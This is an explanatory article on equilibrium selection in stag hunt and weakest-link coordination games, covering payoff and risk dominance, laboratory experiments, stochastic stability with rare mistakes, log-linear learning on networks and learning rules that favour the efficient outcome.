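# Equilibrium selection by deep and language-model agents in coordination games

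## The stag hunt and two ways to rank its outcomes

In a coordination game, each player does best by matching what the others do, and more than one way of matching is stable. For example, drivers can all keep left or all keep right, and both rules are equally good, so the drivers only need to agree. The harder games have one stable outcome that is better for everyone than another, but the players may still end up at the worse one. Game theorists call the problem of which outcome the players reach *equilibrium selection*. Economists study it with human subjects, and mathematicians with populations of simple learners. Computer scientists also study it with reinforcement learning programs, which learn by trial and error from numerical rewards, and with language models, which read a description of the game and reply with a choice.

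The standard example goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who wrote in 1755 about hunters waiting for a stag. In the version retold in *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* (Miękisz, 2018), two hunters catch the stag only if both stay at their posts, but either can desert and catch a hare alone. The stag is worth more to each than a hare, but a hunter who stays while the other deserts gets nothing.

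The two-player game has four possible payoffs. Each player earns h if both hunt and m if both forage. If only one hunts, the hunter earns g and the forager earns c. In a stag hunt, h > c ≥ m > g. The table shows a player's own payoff, with the values from the running example.

| | Partner hunts | Partner forages |
|---|---|---|
| **Player hunts** | h = 2 | g = −3 |
| **Player forages** | c = 1 | m = 1 |

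A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing their own choice alone. If both players hunt, a player who switches to foraging lowers their payoff from 2 to 1. If both forage, a player who switches to hunting lowers their payoff from 1 to −3. So "all hunt" and "all forage" are Nash equilibria. One hunter beside one forager is not, because either would gain by copying the other.

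### The hunting threshold

Suppose a player believes that the partner will hunt with probability p. The two actions then have these expected payoffs:

- hunting: p × h + (1 − p) × g
- foraging: p × c + (1 − p) × m

Hunting pays more when p × (h − c) > (1 − p) × (m − g). The left side is the cost of foraging beside a hunter, weighted by the chance of meeting one. The right side is the cost of hunting beside a forager, weighted in the same way. Solving for p gives the hunting threshold:

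p* = (m − g) / ((h − c) + (m − g))

In the running example p* = 4 / (1 + 4) = 0.8, so a player should hunt only if at least 80 per cent sure that the partner will hunt. Changing only g lowers this threshold to 2/3, or about 0.67, when g = −1, and to 0.5 when g = 0. All three games have the same two equilibria with the same payoffs, 2 each for hunting and 1 each for foraging. Neither player receives g at either equilibrium, but raising it to 0 changes the odds a player needs before hunting makes sense from four-to-one to even.

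In a third equilibrium, both players hunt with the threshold probability p*, which leaves each indifferent between the two actions. In the running example, each player's average payoff is then 1, no better than foraging, and any small shift in beliefs moves the players away from this equilibrium.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten gave the two standard ways to rank equilibria in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). One equilibrium *payoff-dominates* another if it gives every player at least as much and some player more. "All hunt" meets this condition in every stag hunt because h is greater than m.

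*Risk dominance* compares how much players lose by departing alone from each equilibrium. A player who abandons "all hunt" loses h − c, and one who abandons "all forage" loses m − g. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses. When both players face the same payoffs, the products are (h − c)² for hunting and (m − g)² for foraging. Foraging is therefore risk-dominant exactly when m − g exceeds h − c, which is the same condition as p* above one half. Equivalently, the risk-dominant action is the one that does better on average against a partner who chooses by tossing a coin. In the running example, the products are 1 for hunting and 16 for foraging. With g = 0, they are equal, and neither equilibrium risk-dominates the other.

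Harsanyi and Selten put payoff dominance ahead of risk dominance in 1988, and Harsanyi reversed the order in 1995. The argument for payoff dominance is that everyone can see which equilibrium is best and nobody has a reason to want another. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, finds this argument weakest in what it requires players to believe about each other. Even if hunting is obviously right, each player must also think it likely that the others find it obvious, and that they expect the same of everyone else.

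Games with the same best outcome can differ greatly in how confident a player must be that their partner will hunt before hunting is the better choice. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, compare two games in which joint hunting gives each player 1, joint foraging gives 0, and foraging beside a hunter gives −1. Hunting alone gives −1 in the first game and −100 in the second. Payoff dominance selects joint hunting in both games, but the probability of a hunting partner above which a player should hunt is 1/3 in the first and about 0.98 in the second. In the second game, a two or three per cent chance that the partner forages is therefore enough to make hunting a mistake.

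### Beliefs that feed on themselves

The threshold also separates the starting beliefs from which players learn to hunt from those that lead them to forage. Suppose two players each choose the better reply to their current belief that the partner will hunt, then move that belief halfway towards what the partner just did. In the running example, if both start at 0.9, both hunt, their beliefs rise to 0.95, and they hunt again. If both start at 0.7, both forage, even though each thinks the partner will probably hunt, and their beliefs drop to 0.35 and then 0.175. If one starts at 0.9 and the other at 0.7, they mismatch for two rounds and both forage from the third.

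An equilibrium's *basin of attraction* is the set of starting points from which learning ends at that equilibrium. If both players start with the same belief, the basin of hunting runs from p* to 1, so its width is 1 − p*, or 0.2 in the running example. The basin of foraging has width 0.8. In a two-action game with the same payoffs for both players, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the wider basin.

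The same dividing line appears when nobody holds beliefs at all. In the *replicator equation*, a standard model of evolution in a large population, the share of players using an action grows when that action earns more than the population's average. Let x be the share who hunt. In the present notation, the equation that Miękisz derives for two actions is

dx/dt = ((h − c) + (m − g)) × x × (1 − x) × (x − p*)

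Every factor except the last is positive while both actions are in use, so the share of hunters rises when it is above p* and falls when it is below.

A basin's width equals the probability of reaching its outcome only if starting beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Hunting would then win one time in five in the running example, but real players may start out far more hopeful or more wary than that. The equation also leaves out chance. Evolutionary theorists who add rare mistakes to the dynamics predict that the risk-dominant outcome prevails in the long run, wherever the population began.

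### Groups and the weakest link

Many joint efforts need more than two people. Suppose that a group has N players, that at least k of them must hunt for the hunt to succeed, and that foraging pays m whatever the others do (so c = m, as in the running example). A player who hunts earns h if at least k − 1 of the other N − 1 players hunt too, and g otherwise. Write Q for the chance that enough of the others hunt. Hunting pays more when Q × h + (1 − Q) × g > m, which rearranges to

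Q > (m − g) / (h − g)

With c = m the right-hand side is just p*. The old threshold survives, but it now applies to the chance that enough others join and no longer to the chance that one partner does. If the others decide independently and each hunts with probability p, then Q is the binomial sum

Q = Σ C(N − 1, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(N − 1 − j), for j from k − 1 to N − 1

where C(N − 1, j) counts the ways of picking j hunters from the others. If everyone is needed, Q shrinks to p^(N − 1), and each of the others must hunt with probability above (p*)^(1/(N − 1)).

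With the running example's payoffs, the required probability is 0.80 in a pair, about 0.95 in a group of five and about 0.98 in a group of fifteen. If only three hunters out of five are needed, it drops to about 0.58, lower than for a pair. Crawford analyzes the extreme case, in which a large population plays a single stag hunt that needs every member. One deserter makes foraging the better choice for everyone else, so the basin of hunting contains only the point where all hunt.

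The *weakest-link game*, or minimum-effort game, is a stag hunt of this kind with more than two actions. Each player chooses a level of effort, and their payoff rises with the lowest effort in the group and falls with their own. Any common level of effort is an equilibrium, because a player who alone raises their effort reduces their own payoff without raising the minimum, and a player who alone lowers it loses more from the lower minimum than they save in effort. The higher the common effort, the better the equilibrium is for every player.

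### How people play

In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) had undergraduates at Texas A&M University play the weakest-link game. Subjects chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to one another. In each round, a subject earned 60 cents plus 20 cents times the group's lowest effort, minus 10 cents times their own. Each made $1.30 if all chose 7 and 70 cents if all chose 1, but a subject who chose 7 when the group's minimum was 1 made 10 cents. The experimenters announced the minimum after every round. In groups of 14 to 16, first choices varied widely, but within ten rounds 72 per cent of subjects had reached the lowest effort. The experimenters then made effort free, and 96 per cent chose 7 by the fifth round, so the subjects clearly understood which outcome paid most. When the cost returned, 84 per cent were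 choosing 1 within five rounds. Crawford describes the design and results in detail.

Pairs with the same payoff table behaved differently. When partners stayed together, 90 per cent reached the highest effort within seven rounds. Efforts drifted with no clear trend when partners changed each round. The group threshold fits this pattern rather well. If players consider only efforts 7 and 1, the payoffs are h = 1.30, c = m = 0.70 and g = 0.10, which gives p* = 0.5. A pair is then exactly on the boundary between the two rankings, while in a group of fifteen each of the others would have to choose 7 with probability above 0.95 for 7 to be the better choice. The threshold doesn't explain why the fixed pairs succeeded, since they had the same payoffs as the pairs that drifted. Crawford's explanation is that a subject who keeps the same partner can choose high effort now to influence what the partner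 does later.

Dal Bó and colleagues studied how hunting varies with the threshold. They first pooled eight earlier two-player experiments with 970 subjects. Three of the eight included a game that matches the running example apart from a change of units. In that game, 41 per cent of subjects hunted in the first round and 13 per cent in the eighth. In games with other payoffs but the same threshold of 0.8, as many as 71 per cent hunted by the eighth round. Part of that spread seems to come from how partners were matched, because people hunted more in experiments where the same two could expect to meet more often.

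For a cleaner comparison, they had 70 Brown University students play sixteen stag hunts side by side for fifteen rounds, with a new partner each round. Joint hunting always paid 90 points and joint foraging 60, and only c and g varied. (In half the games c was below 60, so a forager did worse beside a hunter than beside another forager. The formula for p* still holds.) Six of the sixteen games show the pattern:

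| c | g | Threshold p* | Hunting, round 1 | Hunting, round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 10 | 0.91 | 40% | 9% |
| 85 | 40 | 0.80 | 60% | 50% |
| 65 | 20 | 0.62 | 47% | 20% |
| 45 | 20 | 0.47 | 59% | 40% |
| 45 | 30 | 0.40 | 74% | 80% |
| 25 | 40 | 0.24 | 84% | 97% |

Hunting becomes more common as the threshold falls, and the difference grows with experience. But risk dominance alone predicts play in any single game poorly. Half of the students hunted at a threshold of 0.80, where foraging is risk-dominant, and fewer than half hunted at 0.47, where hunting is risk-dominant. Groups also played differently under identical payoffs. In a game with a threshold of about 0.43, hunting rose above 90 per cent in one session and fell below 20 per cent in another. Risk aversion does not explain the results, since a second set of students played almost the same way under a payment scheme that removed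 any reason for caution about risk.

Whether subjects saw the game alone or alongside others mattered more. In the game with c = 65 and g = 20, hunting ended at 20 per cent when the game appeared on a screen with fifteen others. Dal Bó and colleagues then gave new subjects only that game, and hunting rose with experience to high levels.

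## Populations that make rare mistakes: why the risk-dominant convention wins

In a stag hunt where every player chooses the better reply to what the others are doing, the starting point decides whether the population ends up hunting or foraging. Two models published in 1993 removed this dependence by letting players make occasional mistakes. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied a fixed population whose members react to one another's current choices. H. Peyton Young studied a society whose members react to a sample of past play. In both models, once mistakes are rare enough, the population spends almost all its time at the risk-dominant equilibrium, even if the other equilibrium gives everyone a higher payoff.

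### A population with a small error rate

Weidenholzer (2010), in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, sets out a version of the Mailath, Kandori and Rob model in which each period runs as follows:

1. Every player meets every other player equally often, so only the mix of hunters and foragers matters, not who they are.
2. Each player gets the chance to revise with some fixed probability below one. The others keep their current action.
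3. A player who revises picks the action that pays more against the others' current choices, with no attempt to forecast what they will do next.
4. With a small probability ε, a player does the opposite of what this rule prescribes. The mistake may be a slip, a deliberate experiment or the arrival of a newcomer who doesn't know the history.

With 20 players, the population has 21 possible states, from no hunters to 20. The chance of each next state depends only on the present one, so the process is a *Markov chain*. If ε is zero, the chain eventually reaches "all hunt" or "all forage" and stays there. If ε is positive, mistakes can move the population from any state to any other, so the share of time it spends in each state settles to a long-run value that doesn't depend on where it started.

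In Miękisz's statement of Foster and Young's definition, a state is *stochastically stable* if its long-run probability stays above zero as the chance of a mistake goes to zero. "All hunt" and "all forage" are both stable without mistakes, so the question is which one the population still spends a non-negligible share of its time in when mistakes are very rare.

### Counting mistakes

Which convention wins depends on how many mistakes it takes to leave each state. Suppose the running example, with its threshold of 0.8, starts at "all hunt". If three players forage by mistake, each remaining hunter faces 16 hunters among the other 19 players, or 0.84, and keeps hunting. If four do, each remaining hunter faces only 15, or 0.79, and foraging becomes the better reply. The four foragers each face 16 hunters and would rather go back to hunting, so the outcome depends on who revises first. If one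 more hunter switches before any forager returns, foraging becomes the better reply for everyone. Leaving "all hunt" therefore takes 4 mistakes.

To leave "all forage", the population has to reach the same tipping point of 16 hunters and 4 foragers from the other side, which takes exactly 16 mistakes. (Mailath and colleagues' original rule compares the average earnings of hunters and foragers, and a player using it ignores the effect of their own switch on the mix. It gives 4 and 17.)

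The same method works for the milder versions of the game, in which only the payoff for hunting alone changes:

| g | Threshold p* | Mistakes to leave "all hunt" | Mistakes to leave "all forage" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.80 | 4 | 16 |
| −1 | 0.67 | 7 | 13 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 10 | 10 |

When mistakes are independent, the chance of a particular set of 4 is proportional to ε^4, and the chance of a particular set of 16 to ε^16. As ε shrinks, the set of 16 becomes ever less likely relative to the set of 4.

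An exact formula is available if one randomly chosen player revises in each period. That player hunts with probability ε if 15 or fewer of the others hunt, and with probability 1 − ε if 16 or more do. Write μ(k) for the long-run probability of having k hunters. The number of hunters changes by at most one at a time, so over a long stretch the population must move from k to k + 1 as often as it moves back. This gives

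μ(k + 1) / μ(k) = ((20 − k) / (k + 1)) × (chance of hunting when k others hunt / chance of foraging when k others hunt)

Now multiply these ratios from k = 0 to k = 19. The first factors cancel to 1. The second factor is ε/(1 − ε) for the sixteen values of k from 0 to 15, and (1 − ε)/ε for the four values from 16 to 19. What remains is

μ(all hunt) / μ(all forage) = (ε / (1 − ε))^12

The exponent is 16 − 4 = 12. At ε = 0.1, "all forage" is about 280 billion times as common as "all hunt", and at ε = 0.01 it is about 9 × 10^23 times as common. Even at ε = 0.4, when players choose the better action only three times in five, it is 130 times as common. With g = −1 the exponent falls to 6, and with g = 0 it is zero, so the two outcomes are equally common.

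These counts depend on the payoff from joint hunting only through h − c, the loss to a player who switches to foraging while the other keeps hunting. If h and c both rise by 100, joint hunting gives each player 102 and a forager beside a hunter gets 101, but the threshold remains 0.8 and the counts remain 4 and 16. The population still ends up foraging, with each player getting 1 instead of the 102 available from joint hunting.

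### Samples of past play, resistances and trees

In Young's model, different players take turns at the game. Each new player looks at s rounds, chosen at random from a record of the last m, and plays the better reply to that sample, apart from occasional mistakes. The players need no common knowledge of the game and never see the whole population. According to *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008), if players make no mistakes and s is small enough relative to m, play in a broad class of games settles into a convention that has lasted as long as anyone can remember. Bokrantz, in an essay on the model, writes that any pure equilibrium can be the convention when the mistake rate is exactly zero, but only the stochastically stable ones remain likely when the rate is small and positive.

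The number of mistakes needed now depends on the sample size, not the number of people. Suppose each player in the running example samples 12 past choices. After a long history of hunting, 3 mistaken foragers in one sample reduce the share of hunters to 0.75, and the player who draws that sample will forage. After a long history of foraging, a sample needs 10 mistaken hunters before hunting pays. The mistakes can happen at different times, as long as they are in the record together, where several players in a row may sample them.

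Young also gave a general method for games with more than two conventions. The *resistance* from one convention to another is the smallest number of mistakes that can take the population there. A *tree* rooted at a convention is a set of arrows between conventions in which each of the others has one arrow leaving it and every path of arrows ends at the root. Each convention is scored by the tree rooted at it with the lowest total resistance, summed over the arrows. The stochastically stable convention is the one with the lowest score.

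Suppose, for example, that a society has three possible conventions with these resistances:

| From | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 2 | 5 |
| **B** | 3 | – | 2 |
| **C** | 6 | 4 | – |

The tree rooted at C that requires the fewest mistakes runs from A to B and from B to C, for a total of 2 + 2 = 4. The minimum is 2 + 4 = 6 for trees rooted at B and 3 + 4 = 7 for trees rooted at A, so C is stochastically stable. Moving directly from A to C would take 5 mistakes, but each step through B takes 2, and the population can stay at B for any length of time in between. With only two conventions, each tree has a single arrow, and the method reduces to comparing 4 with 16.

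Weidenholzer traces the underlying algorithm to the mathematicians Freidlin and Wentzell, on whose work both 1993 models are based. With this algorithm, theorists don't have to calculate the full long-run distribution, which is impractical for most games.

### Soft best replies and the potential function

The models so far treat all mistakes as equally likely, regardless of how much payoff they lose. In *log-linear learning*, mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer. In each period, one randomly chosen player revises and picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × payoff), where the payoff is what that action would earn against the others' current actions. The number β measures how sharply players respond to payoffs. At β = 0 they choose uniformly at random, and as β grows their choices approach exact best replies.

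In the running example with β = 1, a player beside a hunter gets 2 from hunting and 1 from foraging, and mistakenly forages 27 per cent of the time. A player beside a forager gets −3 from hunting and 1 from foraging, and mistakenly hunts less than 2 per cent of the time.

The long-run behaviour has a simple formula because the stag hunt is a *potential game*. In such a game, a single function Φ of everyone's actions tracks all the players' incentives: whenever one player switches, Φ changes by exactly as much as that player's own payoff. For two players of the running example, a suitable potential is

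- Φ = h − c = 1 if both hunt
- Φ = m − g = 4 if both forage
- Φ = 0 if they mismatch

For example, a player who leaves joint hunting loses 1, and the potential falls from 1 to 0. A player who leaves joint foraging loses 4, and the potential falls from 4 to 0. The potential is highest when both players forage, even though they earn a total of 2 by foraging and would earn 4 by hunting, so it does not measure welfare.

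Under log-linear learning, the long-run probability of each combination of actions is proportional to e^(βΦ). Statistical physicists know this as the Gibbs distribution. For two players it gives:

| β | Both hunt | Both forage | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 67% | 18% |
| 1 | 4.6% | 92% | 3.4% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 99.7% | 0.1% |

Sharper responses make joint hunting less common. Players who choose completely at random hunt together a quarter of the time, while players at β = 2 do so about once in 400 periods. As β goes to infinity, all the probability moves to the outcome with the highest potential, which is the risk-dominant one in a two-action game of this kind.

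### How long the population takes

All these results describe the share of time a population spends in each convention over the very long run, which may be longer than any real population lasts. Weidenholzer lists this as the first of three drawbacks of models in which everybody meets everybody. A small ε makes the prediction sharp, but it also makes the mistakes needed to change the convention rare, and the number needed grows in proportion to the population.

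The wait can be calculated exactly in the version with one revision per period. Suppose everyone in the running example starts by hunting, the mistake rate is 1 per cent, and each player revises once a day on average. The last column gives the expected time until foraging is the better reply for everyone.

| Players | Mistakes to leave "all hunt" | Mistakes to leave "all forage" | Expected time until hunting collapses |
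|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 5 months |
| 20 | 4 | 16 | 22 years |
| 40 | 8 | 32 | about 80,000 years |
| 100 | 20 | 80 | about 7 × 10^15 years |

These figures are for leaving hunting, which is easier to leave than foraging. With 20 players, moving from foraging back to hunting takes about 10^24 times as long. More frequent mistakes shorten the wait. With 20 players and a mistake rate of 10 per cent, hunting collapses within about six revisions per player. But a population of 100 that starts out hunting and rarely errs will still be hunting at the end of any economically relevant period. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, drew the same conclusion for large populations with uniform matching, where history largely determines play.

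### Neighbours on a circle

Ellison responded by changing who meets whom. People mostly deal with a few neighbours or colleagues rather than with random members of society. Ellison found that when players interact only with small sets of neighbours, evolutionary forces may determine the outcome after all.

The mechanism is easiest to see on a circle where each player plays the running example with the person on either side. A player with one hunting and one foraging neighbour prefers to forage, because a hunting share of one half is well below 0.8. If two adjacent players forage by mistake, each gives the other a reason to continue, and the hunters on either side now have a foraging neighbour too. Those hunters switch, then their neighbours switch, and foraging spreads around the circle in both directions without further mistakes. One mistake can be enough if a neighbour revises before the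 player who made it does.

Hunting cannot spread in this way. A player needs two hunting neighbours to prefer hunting, so a block of hunters surrounded by foragers shrinks from its ends. Any two adjacent foragers keep each other foraging. To move a circle of 20 from foraging to hunting, mistakes must break up every such pair, which requires at least 10 mistakes, one at every other position. The circle therefore needs 1 mistake to move to foraging and 10 to move to hunting, compared with 4 and 16 when everyone meets everyone.

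On a circle of 100 players with a mistake rate of 1 per cent, the first lasting cluster of foragers appears after about 150 revisions. If no second cluster formed, the first would cover the circle after about 5,000 more revisions, or 50 days at one revision per player per day. When all 100 players meet one another, the corresponding wait is 7 × 10^15 years. In practice, several clusters start in different places and meet, which is why, as Weidenholzer explains, convergence speed doesn't depend on population size.

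Human players have shown a similar difference. In *Coordination and local interaction* (1998), subjects repeatedly played a three-player game with a payoff-dominant and a risk-dominant equilibrium. Those in fixed groups quickly coordinated on the payoff-dominant equilibrium, while those who played with their neighbours around a circle eventually coordinated on the risk-dominant one. The circle results fit Ellison's account well. The fixed-group results are harder to interpret because subjects could also choose the risky action to influence what the same partners did later.

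### What more connections do

Ellison's result shows that populations move to the risk-dominant action faster on sparse networks than on dense ones. However, Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos (2026) found in *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality* that, while β stays finite, the long-run probability that everyone plays that action rises with the number of connections.

Their players use log-linear learning on a network, and each earns the sum of the payoffs from separate stag hunts with all their neighbours. The potential of the whole network is then a sum over its links. In the payoffs of the running example, each link between two hunters contributes 1, each link between two foragers contributes 4, and each mismatched link contributes nothing. If the network has L links, "all forage" has potential 4L and "all hunt" has potential L, so

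μ(all hunt) / μ(all forage) = e^(−3βL)

A circle of 20 players has L = 20 links, and a fully connected network of 20 players has L = 190. At β = 0.1, "all hunt" is about 1/400 as likely as "all forage" on the circle and about 10^−25 times as likely in the fully connected network.

Wang and colleagues prove that adding any link raises the long-run probability of the risk-dominant profile. They also bound the β, or sharpness of response to payoffs, that players need to reach a given level of coordination. If every player has K neighbours, an upper bound on the required β falls in proportion to 1/K. For all 20 players in the running example to forage together 95 per cent of the time, the required β is at most about 2.0 on the circle and 0.21 when all players are linked. For a fixed number of links, spreading them evenly across players works best when β is small or the population is very large.

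Part of this effect arises because a player's payoff is the sum of its payoffs against all its neighbours. A player with 19 neighbours makes one choice for 19 games, so a mistake loses more payoff and becomes less likely. If players responded to their *average* payoff per neighbour, the K in the bound would cancel, and extra links would no longer reduce the β that the bound requires. The result therefore applies most clearly to settings in which extra partners increase how much a player can gain or lose from one choice.

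Whether more links favour hunting depends on the threshold. Wang and colleagues illustrate their theorems with 14 players and a threshold of 0.3, where hunting is risk-dominant and more links produce more hunting. At the running example's threshold of 0.8, the same theorems imply that more links produce more foraging. In the limit of exact best replies, the number of links no longer affects the long-run outcome, though it still affects how fast the population reaches it.

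### What the prediction assumes

The counts of 4 and 16 apply only to a population. If just two players use the rule with equally likely mistakes, one mistake is enough to leave either outcome, because when one player switches, the other's better reply changes. The exponent in the ratio becomes zero, and "both hunt" and "both forage" are equally common in the long run. For a pair to favor the risk-dominant outcome, the rule needs another feature, such as mistakes that are less likely when they lose more payoff. Log-linear learning has this feature, and it selects foraging even for two players.

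Stochastic stability describes a fixed population as the mistake rate goes to zero. Miękisz warns that it can mislead when the rate is fixed and the population is large. At a mistake rate of 10 per cent, 20 players who have settled on foraging all forage at once only 12 per cent of the time, and 200 players almost never do. This hardly matters in the stag hunt, because most players still forage at any moment. But Miękisz gives examples of three-action games on networks where, at a low but fixed mistake rate, players in large populations use the stochastically stable action arbitrarily rarely.

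The prediction that the risk-dominant convention wins assumes that mistakes are independent and equally common everywhere. Bergin and Lipman, whose work Weidenholzer reviews, showed that the prediction depends on how the noise is specified. Suppose players in the running example err with probability ε when most of the population forages, but with the much smaller probability ε^5 when most of it hunts. Leaving "all hunt" still takes 4 mistakes, but the probability of making them all is now proportional to ε^20, against ε^16 for leaving "all forage", so hunting wins. Independence also matters. *Coalitional stochastic stability* argues that stochastic stability can give unrealistic results in games where players can act as coalitions. For example, sixteen foragers could agree to hunt together, which would move the population away from "all forage" without any mistakes.

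**A fixed list of actions.** Kim and Wong showed that adding an action nobody would choose on purpose can change the outcome. For example, suppose the 20 players have a third action that always pays −10, and a hunter earns 80 from meeting someone who takes it, while a forager still earns 1. If one forager in an all-foraging population takes the third action by mistake, hunting becomes the better reply for the other 19. That single mistake is enough to move the population away from "all forage", so hunting is selected. Weidenholzer reports that under local interaction, the prediction still holds when such actions are added or the noise changes, if the population is large enough.

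The prediction that the risk-dominant convention wins assumes unlimited time. When agents interact only with their neighbors on a circle, the population may reach that convention soon enough that the wait can be ignored. In a large population where everyone meets everyone, the first few rounds matter far more than the long-run distribution because they determine which basin of attraction the population enters. An experiment that stops after fifteen rounds mostly tests those early choices.

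Players in these models do not consider how their choices will affect what others do later. In the model of Mailath and colleagues, they also forget the past and react only to the present mix of choices, while Young's players have a record of past play. Neither kind would hunt today to persuade a partner to hunt tomorrow, which is the motive Crawford suggests for the fixed pairs of students. The risk-dominant convention's success also depends on players working out a better reply. Populations that instead copy whoever has earned the most can settle on hunting.

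## Learning rules that lead to the payoff-dominant outcome instead

Moving 20 foragers to hunting takes 16 mistakes if each player chooses the better reply to the whole population and is equally likely to err in every situation. If players learn differently or err for different reasons, the same stag hunt can end with everyone hunting.

### Copying whoever earned more

Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996), in *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching*, kept the rare mistakes of the 1993 models but changed how players meet and adjust. Each player meets one randomly drawn partner per period instead of everyone. The population then moves towards whichever action earned more on average in the games actually played. As mistakes become rarer, the population settles on the payoff-dominant equilibrium, whether or not it is risk-dominant.

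Suppose 20 players in the running example all forage and earn 1, and everyone copies the better-paid action at the end of each period. Then two players hunt by mistake. Usually each meets a forager and earns −3, and hunting disappears. But one time in nineteen the two hunters meet each other and earn 2 each, while the 18 foragers earn 1, so everyone copies the hunters. If each player met all the others, as in the model of Kandori, Mailath and Rob, the two hunters would average about −2.7 and nobody would copy them.

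It takes four mistakes to move the population from hunting to foraging, compared with two to move it the other way. Foragers always earn 1 in this game, so hunting loses its lead only when the hunters' average drops below 1, which happens if more than a fifth of the hunters meet a forager. Three mistaken foragers aren't enough, because even if each meets a hunter, 14 hunters earn 2 and three earn −3, for an average of 1.1. Four mistaken foragers can bring the average below 1.

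Robson and Vega-Redondo also found that convergence is relatively fast. It requires only that two players hunt by mistake in the same period and are matched with each other. At a mistake rate of 1 per cent, the 20 foragers wait about 1,200 periods for this to happen. A hunting population lasts about 34,000 periods before it returns to foraging, so over the long run the players hunt about 97 per cent of the time.

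### Too few players, or too many

The argument needs a population of some minimum size, because a single forager does more damage to the hunters' average in a small group. Miękisz, in *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players*, shows that foraging wins whenever the number of players is below

(2h − c − g) / (h − c)

In the running example, this minimum population is 6. With four players, one mistaken forager leaves three hunters, one of whom earns −3, which lowers the hunters' average to 1/3. With 6 to 10 players, the two counts tie at two mistakes each, and with 12 or more, hunting is selected. The minimum can be much larger in other games. If hunting alone earned −100, foraging would be selected in any population of fewer than 103.

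Foraging can prevail again in very large populations. In the running example, hunters earn more than foragers only if over 80 per cent of them meet other hunters, which is the threshold p* applied to actual meetings. If there are only two hunters, they can reach 100 per cent by being matched with each other. If 200 of 2,000 players hunt, close to a tenth of the hunters will meet another hunter, and a share above 80 per cent is very unlikely. Miękisz proves that if players revise one at a time, then at any low but fixed mistake rate a large enough population mostly forages. Each lucky draw adds only one hunter, so hunting needs a long run of luck to spread. If everyone revises at the same moment, one lucky draw converts the whole population, and hunting prevails in large populations too.

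Letting players meet many partners before they revise their strategies has the same effect as adding players, since both average out chance in who meets whom. According to Miękisz's lecture notes, when players revise one at a time and make mistakes at a low, fixed rate, a growing population switches equilibrium twice, from foraging to hunting and back to foraging.

### Mistake rates that differ between conventions

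Players who still choose better replies can also end up hunting if they err less often when they hunt, as in the example with mistake rates of ε and ε^5. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, work out how large the difference must be. In their game, joint hunting pays 8, joint foraging pays 6, a lone hunter gets 0 and a forager beside a hunter gets 4, so the threshold is 0.6. Players err with probability ε when foraging is the better reply and ε^a when hunting is.

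In a large population of N players, leaving "all forage" takes about 0.6N mistakes, which has a probability of order ε^(0.6N). Leaving "all hunt" takes about 0.4N mistakes, which has a probability of order ε^(0.4aN). "All hunt" is therefore harder to leave when 0.4a > 0.6, or a > 1.5. For any threshold p*, the condition is a > p* / (1 − p*), so a must exceed 4 in the running example. A fixed ratio between the two error rates would not be enough. If players always erred ten times less often when hunting, the limit as ε goes to zero would still be foraging.

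Their general theorem covers any finite game and almost any way of adding mistakes. It shows that mistake rates, all as small as one likes, can be chosen to bring the process with mistakes arbitrarily close to any one of the long-run patterns that the process without mistakes could settle into. These patterns include every strict equilibrium, where each player would lose by switching alone. Anyone who relies on the 1993 prediction therefore needs a reason to believe that mistakes become rare equally fast everywhere.

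Bergin and Lipman doubt the usual justification, that mistakes represent experiments. People who earn 8, the highest payoff in the game, have little reason to experiment, while people who earn 6 might well try for 8, which would favour hunting. In response, van Damme and Weibull's *Evolution in Games with Endogenous Mistake Probabilities* (2002) models players who weigh the effort of avoiding mistakes against the payoff they would lose by making them. Kolstad's *Evolution with endogenous mutations* reports that this makes mistakes rarer in the risk-dominant equilibrium, which restores the original prediction. In the running example, a mistake loses 4 for a forager among foragers but only 1 for a hunter among hunters, so players who care about losses are more careful when foraging. Kolstad attributes the result to this concern for losses, not to the effort of avoiding mistakes. Log-linear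 learning also assumes that players respond to losses in this way. Both accounts of mistakes are plausible, but they favour opposite outcomes.

The dispute matters less when players interact with their neighbours. Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi prove in *Contagion and State Dependent Mutations* that the risk-dominant equilibrium is then selected under any given pattern of mistake rates if the population is large enough. On the circle of 20 players, where the counts are 1 and 10, hunting would be selected only if a exceeded 10, and on a circle of 100 only if it exceeded 50.

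### Players who settle when they are content

The rules so far came from economists who wanted to describe how people learn. Engineers can instead choose a rule for the outcome it produces. Marden, Young and Pao (2011), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, designed one that leads to the highest total payoff without any communication between players. Each player has a mood, content or discontent, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. In a game with n players, each round runs as follows:

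1. A discontent player picks an action at random, with all actions equally likely.
2. A content player repeats its last action, except that with probability ε^n it tries another. (An even smaller probability also works.)
3. A content player stays content if nobody's action has changed. In every other case, the player becomes content with probability ε^(1 − payoff) and otherwise discontent.

Adding 3 to every payoff and dividing by 5 fits the running example into this range. Joint hunting then gives each player 1, joint foraging gives each 0.8, and hunting alone gives 0. When both players are discontent and choosing at random, hunting together makes each content with probability ε^0 = 1, so they settle at once. Foraging together makes each content with probability ε^0.2, so both become content with probability ε^0.4, which is about 1 in 40 at ε = 0.0001.

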